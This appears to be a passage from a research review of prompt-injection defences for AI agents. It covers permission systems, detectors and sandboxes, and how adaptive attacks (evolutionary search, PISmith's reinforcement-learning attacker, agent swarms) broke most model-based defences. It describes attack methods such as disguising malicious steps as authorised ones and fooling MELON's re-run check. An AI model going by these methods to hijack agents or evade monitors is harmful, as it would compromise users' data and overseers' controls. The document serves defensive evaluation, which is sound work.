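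A price limit alone would let a hijacked agent place two $49 orders when the user allowed only one purchase below $50, so CELLMATE can also count requests. Amazon's order request does not contain the total, so the extension has to read it from the page and make sure it is up to date.

Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE's blocking on GitLab, a site for managing code. Existing test attacks rarely succeeded even without a defence, so the researchers wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent. The scripts tried actions such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's login key. The user's task allowed only reading and writing GitLab issues, which are reports and discussions about a project, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts.

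This test is strong in one respect, because it does not depend on how persuasive an injection is. But all 12 attacks needed actions that the policy did not allow. The agent could still have written a secret in an issue comment, because CELLMATE does not check what comments contain. Meng and colleagues say that this limit applies to permission systems in general. They left out the Reddit attacks from the same benchmark because most are permitted actions with harmful content, such as posting a phishing message.

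Choosing the policies is a second possible weak point. On 209 tasks involving shops, travel sites and code-hosting sites, three leading models chose exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in every category. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in values, getting everything right on 81% to 97% of 32 shopping tasks. Some mistakes only block the user's task, as when a model allowed the agent to create a list but not to rename it, but others give the agent more permissions than it needs.

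The extension made page loading 7% to 15% slower, which hardly matters because the model takes much longer. The sitemaps are a larger obstacle, because someone would have to write one for every website and keep it up to date. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand, covering 51 of GitLab's functions. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user has no more protection than before. CELLMATE also does not cover websites that send changes through WebSockets, which are connections that stay open for continuous updates.

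*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for the Gemini agent in Chrome, which sets rules for whole websites instead of single actions and does not need the websites to cooperate. For each task, a model that has not read any web pages decides which sites are relevant. The agent can read some of these sites, and can click and type on others. This limits where private data can come from and where it can go. Ordinary code also blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public one, so an attacker cannot have the model hide a reset code in an invented address.

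The first version kept only one list, of the sites where the agent can both read and act. Even the full design cannot distinguish commenting on a GitLab project from deleting it, because both happen on the same site. Chrome therefore relies on a separate model to compare each proposed action with the user's request. This model receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so an attacker would find it hard to influence directly. It can still be wrong about an action, and Parker gives no measured success rate for attacks on any part of the design.

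Chrome also asks the user to confirm certain steps. Ordinary code checks whether a site is on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks for confirmation before the agent opens it. Signing in with a saved password also requires confirmation, and the model never receives the password. The protection is less certain for purchases and messages. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before these, and that Google is still working on cases its classifiers miss.

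## What adaptive attackers have and have not been shown to break

Researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence have broken most defences that rely on a model to recognise or ignore injections. They have rarely attacked defences that limit what a hijacked model can do.

### How an adaptive test works

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as a loop:

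1. Propose some injections.
2. Try them on the defended system and score the results.
3. Keep the most promising ones.
4. Use them to write better injections, and start again.

The result of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with less access sees only the output probabilities or the output itself. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows how the defence works, an assumption cryptographers have made since the nineteenth century. A defence that relies on a secret design fails once somebody publishes or guesses it.

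An attacker's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an adaptive attacker against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Some cases therefore seem to resist almost any attempt, but a test that stopped after one attempt would have missed most of the successes.

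Attackers can search for injections in several ways:

- Gradient methods change the injection token by token. One well-known method, GCG, makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise just 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues found such methods unreliable on language models.
- In reinforcement learning, a model writes injections and trains on the results.
- In an evolutionary search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts after seeing how the target responded. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts per case.
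- Human red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, write injections by hand.

### How PISmith trains its attacker

PISmith, the attack that Peng and colleagues used against SecOPD, relies on reinforcement learning. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, started with a small open model of 4 billion parameters and trained it on 100 question-answering examples. The attacker sees only the target's replies. For each example it writes a group of injections, and each one earns a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The training signal for injection i is

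Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that one injection in ten works. Then r̄ is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, so the successful injection gets a signal of +3 and each failure gets −0.33. Training makes the attacker more likely to write something like the success.

Against a strong defence, successes are so rare that this goes wrong in two ways. The attacker may copy the few injections that worked and stop trying anything else. PISmith counters this by rewarding variety whenever the attacker's output becomes too uniform, with a larger reward when fewer attacks succeed. The many failures can also drown out the few successes, so PISmith multiplies the signal of each success by

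γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1) × (τ − r̄) / τ

as long as r̄ is below a threshold τ. With γ_max = 5 and an invented threshold of 0.2, the success in the example would count three times as much.

Neither correction helps much if no injection works. All the rewards are then zero, so every Aᵢ is zero and there is no success to amplify. Dhouib and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried PISmith on RAISED.

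Yin and colleagues tested eight defences on 13 datasets, with ten injections per case, and concluded that none combined high utility with resistance to adaptive attacks. A later defence, SecOPD, weakens that conclusion because it cut the PISmith attack's success rate to 9% with no loss of average utility. However, PISmith's attacker is a small model, and stronger ones are now available.

### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

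Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences in October 2025. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tested eight of the defences on 80 AgentDojo cases. The first figure in each row is for the benchmark's static attack and the second is for their evolutionary search. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last.

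| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detects injections | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0% | 71% |
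| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% |
| Meta-SecAlign, 70 billion parameters | Trains the model to ignore injections | 5% | 96% |

The other four defences also failed. Two of them, RPO (an optimised system prompt) and circuit breakers, target jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. They also made StruQ, a model trained to separate instructions from data, print the attacker's phrase in every case. Data Sentinel looks for injections by checking whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key. The attacker got past it and made the target model do a different task with over 80% accuracy.

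Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know the defence, and in 95% when the attacker had read the MELON paper. The informed attacker added a note telling any system that summarised the file to ignore the malicious instructions, so MELON's second run made no suspicious tool calls.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show how little a static test can reveal. The static attack never succeeded against it, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have had a 0% attack success rate. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one of the seven defences added, depending on the defence.

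Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them which defence was running. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best competitor to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

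Most individual submissions still failed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4%. A weak defence can stop many casual attackers and still fail against a determined one. Stopping the casual attackers matters little if the determined one can send a working injection to everyone.

### Defences that the test left out

None of the 12 defences was a single-task model, a permission system or a sandbox, so the results do not show that adaptive attackers can break these. Nasr and colleagues cite Jatmo only as an example of research that uses a fixed set of attacks. They did not test CaMeL, the tool filter or a similar system called IPIGuard because, in most of their scenarios, such a system chooses its actions before it reads the injection, so the attack would have failed.

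Two of the results are still a warning for developers of narrow models. The attack on StruQ, like Piet and colleagues' attacks on Jatmo, tried to make the model print a fixed phrase. StruQ's model follows instructions by design, so the 100% success rate does not carry over to Jatmo, but it shows how much an optimised injection can change the result of this kind of test. The second result concerns circuit breakers, which Yunis and colleagues found to be one of the better methods for making a model refuse tasks outside its scope, though without training an attacker against the defence.

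### Stronger attackers in 2026

By autumn 2026, injections from an earlier public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Researchers at Google DeepMind nevertheless found new ones that worked by having 16 AI agents search together (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). The agents shared notes and a ranking of the best injections, and each could test 20 of its own, for a total of 320 attempts per case.

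In each of the 100 cases, the attacker wanted the model to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one case, the user was booking a tutoring session and the attacker tried to make the model record a blood pressure reading. The table gives attack success, which is 100% minus the resistance rate that Kurakin and colleagues report.

| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash as attacker, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, 320 attempts |
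|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

A developer who tested Gemini 4 Argon with only the weaker attacker would have measured perfect resistance. An adaptive test therefore goes out of date when better attacking models appear, even if the defence stays the same.

These rates may overstate how often an attacker could trigger any single harmful action, since a model that makes a harmless call might still refuse a harmful one. But Kurakin and colleagues point out that a series of harmless steps can cause harm. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all ordinary tasks, but together they make a ransomware attack.

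The researchers switched off all defences outside the model. In all 100 cases, the target tool came from a field that the user's task did not involve, so a filter that kept only the tools the task needed would have removed it, and no injection could have succeeded.

A smaller test left Google's outside defences on. An open model, GLM-5.3, attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash and succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo cases (7.5%) within 25 attempts. That is far below 99%, but the attacker was weaker, had fewer attempts and pursued openly malicious goals, so the outside defences may explain only part of the difference.

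### Adaptive tests of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and similar systems is premature. They claim in their abstract that researchers have validated all of these systems only on static benchmarks, the same method that had made the 12 broken defences look strong. This is an overstatement, as they acknowledge later in the paper. Shi and colleagues had tried adaptive attacks on Progent's policy updates, which succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. But Narisetty and colleagues are right that nobody has applied a standard, independent adaptive test to the whole group.

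In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote and updated the policies. They combined eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with all the attacker's goals and repeated the study three times. Their adaptive injection described the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping that the model updating the policy would allow it.

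| Environment | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. It did worse overall than the static attack, probably because its polite wording, meant to persuade the policy model, made the agent less likely to obey. It did better than the static attack in banking, but Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the rise as within one standard deviation. By their figures, the rise is 1.8 points and the larger of the two standard deviations is 1.3, so the rise is more than one standard deviation. Three runs are still too few to tell whether the attack had some effect there.

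The test agent was also too weak to support many conclusions about current products, and the workspace results can't be used to judge Progent because no attack worked there even without it. The researchers tried only one attack template, used no gradients, and did not attempt an attack that stayed within the permitted tools. They work for LaunchSafe, which bases its security products on the same approach, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. With the defence in place, utility fell by about 18 points and the agent needed roughly 15 times as many model calls.

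*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested ten defences on five models. Its adaptive attack uses a language model to review a ranking of earlier injections, guess why they failed and write a new one. The only feedback is how often each injection succeeds, and the same injection has to work for several different user requests. On GPT-4o-mini, an old OpenAI model, five defences had kept the static attack's success rate near zero. The adaptive attack got past all of them except Progent. Against PIGuard, it raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0%.

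The attacker in *AutoDojo* needs few resources and does not know which defence is running. It resembles a stranger who posts injections on the web and counts his successes, but not an opponent who has read the Progent paper. Together, the tests give some reason to believe Progent is harder to break than a detector, but they do not show how it would fare against an attacker as strong as the one Kurakin and colleagues built.

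### Impossible actions and unlikely ones

Let x be the text of an injection and p(a | x) the chance that it obtains the harmful action a. A static test estimates the average of p(a | x) over a fixed list of texts. An adaptive attacker looks for the text that makes it as large as possible, so the relevant number is

max p(a | x) over all texts x.

Training and detection may lower this maximum, but nobody can measure it, because nobody can try every text. A failed search shows only that this attacker found no successful injection within this budget.

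If a tool is absent and the code that runs tool calls is correct, p(a | x) is zero for every x, so its maximum over x is also zero. This follows from how the software works and does not depend on the attacker's skill.

These defences work only if they are enforced correctly. Narisetty and colleagues apply a standard that James Anderson proposed in 1972 for a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to a resource. The monitor must always run, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) concludes that rules written in a model's prompt fail all three requirements. It adds that the requirements apply to a mechanism, not a whole system. A tool filter might meet all three while the agent leaks the same data through another tool.

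*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked replies before the user saw them. This supports enforcement outside the model, but filtering free text gives a weaker guarantee than withholding a tool from the model. A filter that searches for a known secret can miss it in an encoding the developer did not foresee.

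### What is left for the attacker

An attacker who cannot add an action can misuse one that the task needs, such as a banking agent's transfer tool. Successful injections often present the attacker's goal as part of the user's task. One that got past prompt sandwiching claimed that the agent had to invite a new person to the company's Slack before it could continue. Kurakin and colleagues found that their best attacker made its tool call look more necessary for the user's task than the others did.

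Vague requests make attacks easier. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by whether the user specifies everything, names the action but leaves its details to a document, or leaves even the action to the document. Attacks succeeded much more often against the last kind, such as "do whatever is on Alice's list".

Attackers can also target the step that decides what to permit. Narisetty and colleagues tested this directly with a weak attack, which did not raise Progent's average attack success rate. They also point out a weakness in FIDES that requires no persuasion. If somebody forgets to label a value, FIDES treats it as trusted, and the code then works as designed but enforces the wrong policy.

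The evidence on how well users screen the actions they approve is indirect. Anthropic's users accepted most of Claude Code's requests, but nearly all of those requests were presumably harmless. When Shi and colleagues tested Progent against adaptive attacks, they simulated a user who approves everything, and the attacks succeeded in no more than 4.2% of cases. This suggests that a careless user does not always defeat the defence, but it does not show how often a careful user would notice a well-disguised request.

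The best documented way to break these defences is to exploit errors in the code that enforces them. Researchers have repeatedly used such errors to run commands outside the sandboxes of real coding agents. Systems that track data can also miss leaks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated in practice two of the leaks that it does not record.

Unlike a weakness in a model, a software fault usually has a fix that works against every wording of an injection. But AI attackers are getting better at finding such faults. Kurakin and colleagues compared five attacking models on ExploitBench, a test of skill in exploiting software vulnerabilities. Gemini 4 Argon, which wrote the most successful injections, scored 87.4%, while the others scored between 22.3% and 54.4%. An attacker that is good at writing injections is therefore likely to be good at exploiting software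 faults too.

### Why benchmark scores can mislead

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, showed that the common benchmarks are easy. They placed a language model between the agent and its tools and told it to remove anything suspicious from each tool's output. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this sanitizer cut the success rate of a static attack from 57.7% to 0%. Utility without attacks fell from 83.0% to 74.1%.

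The sanitizer is a model that reads the attacker's text, so it may have the same weakness as the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke. Bhagwatkar and colleagues take their result mainly as a reason to build harder benchmarks. They propose starting with known attacks, moving to more deceptive ones if those fail, and finally using a model that adapts its injections to the defence.

They also found flaws in the benchmarks. ASB, one of the two benchmarks in Progent's original evaluation, records a successful attack whenever the agent calls one of the attacker's tools, even if the tool is harmless. This explains the 16.3% of attacks that ASB counted as successful against the sanitizer. InjecAgent, another common benchmark, does not measure utility.

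The scoring method can also change the result. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs when a language model scored them and 15.4% when fixed checks of the agent's actions were used. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can also exploit a poor scoring method. The one that Nasr and colleagues used against StruQ learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without proving much about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

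A benchmark may also reward the wrong behaviour. *AgentDrift* (2026) relays a warning from *AgentDyn* (2026) that a defence can do well on static tests by ignoring every third-party instruction. In practice, most such instructions are harmless and useful. When *AgentDyn* included them in its tasks, nearly all the defences that had scored near-perfectly on older benchmarks struggled.

Even for a single defence, the loss of utility can be uncertain. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list CaMeL's utility with GPT-4o as 53.6%, about 29 points below the undefended agent in their own test. Narisetty and colleagues quote 77% for CaMeL with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, compared with 84% without the defence. The figures come from different experiments, but a developer who saw only one pair could badly misjudge how much CaMeL would reduce utility.

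### What fair tests would have to measure

A test of a single-task model should let the attacker optimise injections against that model. One version should give the attacker the exact weights, as a worst case, and another only the public base model. A trained attacker may never find a first success, so it should also be able to start with an easier target. RL-Hammer, an earlier attack that Yin and colleagues describe, trains on defended and undefended models together for this reason.

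The test should use goals that real attackers would pursue, such as making a summary call a good product dangerous. It also needs a comparison attacker who writes the same amount of text but includes no instructions. If one fake review with an injection changes the summary no more than an ordinary fake review does, the injection gave the attacker no advantage. Researchers should report attack success for different numbers of attempts and injection lengths, along with the quality of the model's answers to harmless inputs.

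A permission system needs a different test, because whether the model obeys injected instructions is no longer the main question. Testers can assume that the attacker controls the model completely, as Meng and colleagues did with their hostile scripts. Testers should also look for the most harm that permitted actions can do, alone or in sequence, which Meng and colleagues did not. The test should include tasks in which the agent must read something before deciding what to do, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for systems like CaMeL.

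Separate tests should cover the other openings:

- An adaptive attacker should try to make the policy model grant permissions that the task does not need.
- Real users should receive harmful approval requests mixed with many genuine ones, so that researchers can count how many they accept.
- Security testers should attack the enforcing code as they would any other software.

Narisetty and colleagues also recommend reporting how much utility the system keeps, how often it asks for approval and how much extra computing it needs. Researchers should report all these results separately. A single attack success rate of 2% could mean that users approve one harmful request in fifty, which better displays might reduce. It could also mean that 2% of tasks give the attacker everything needed to succeed every time.
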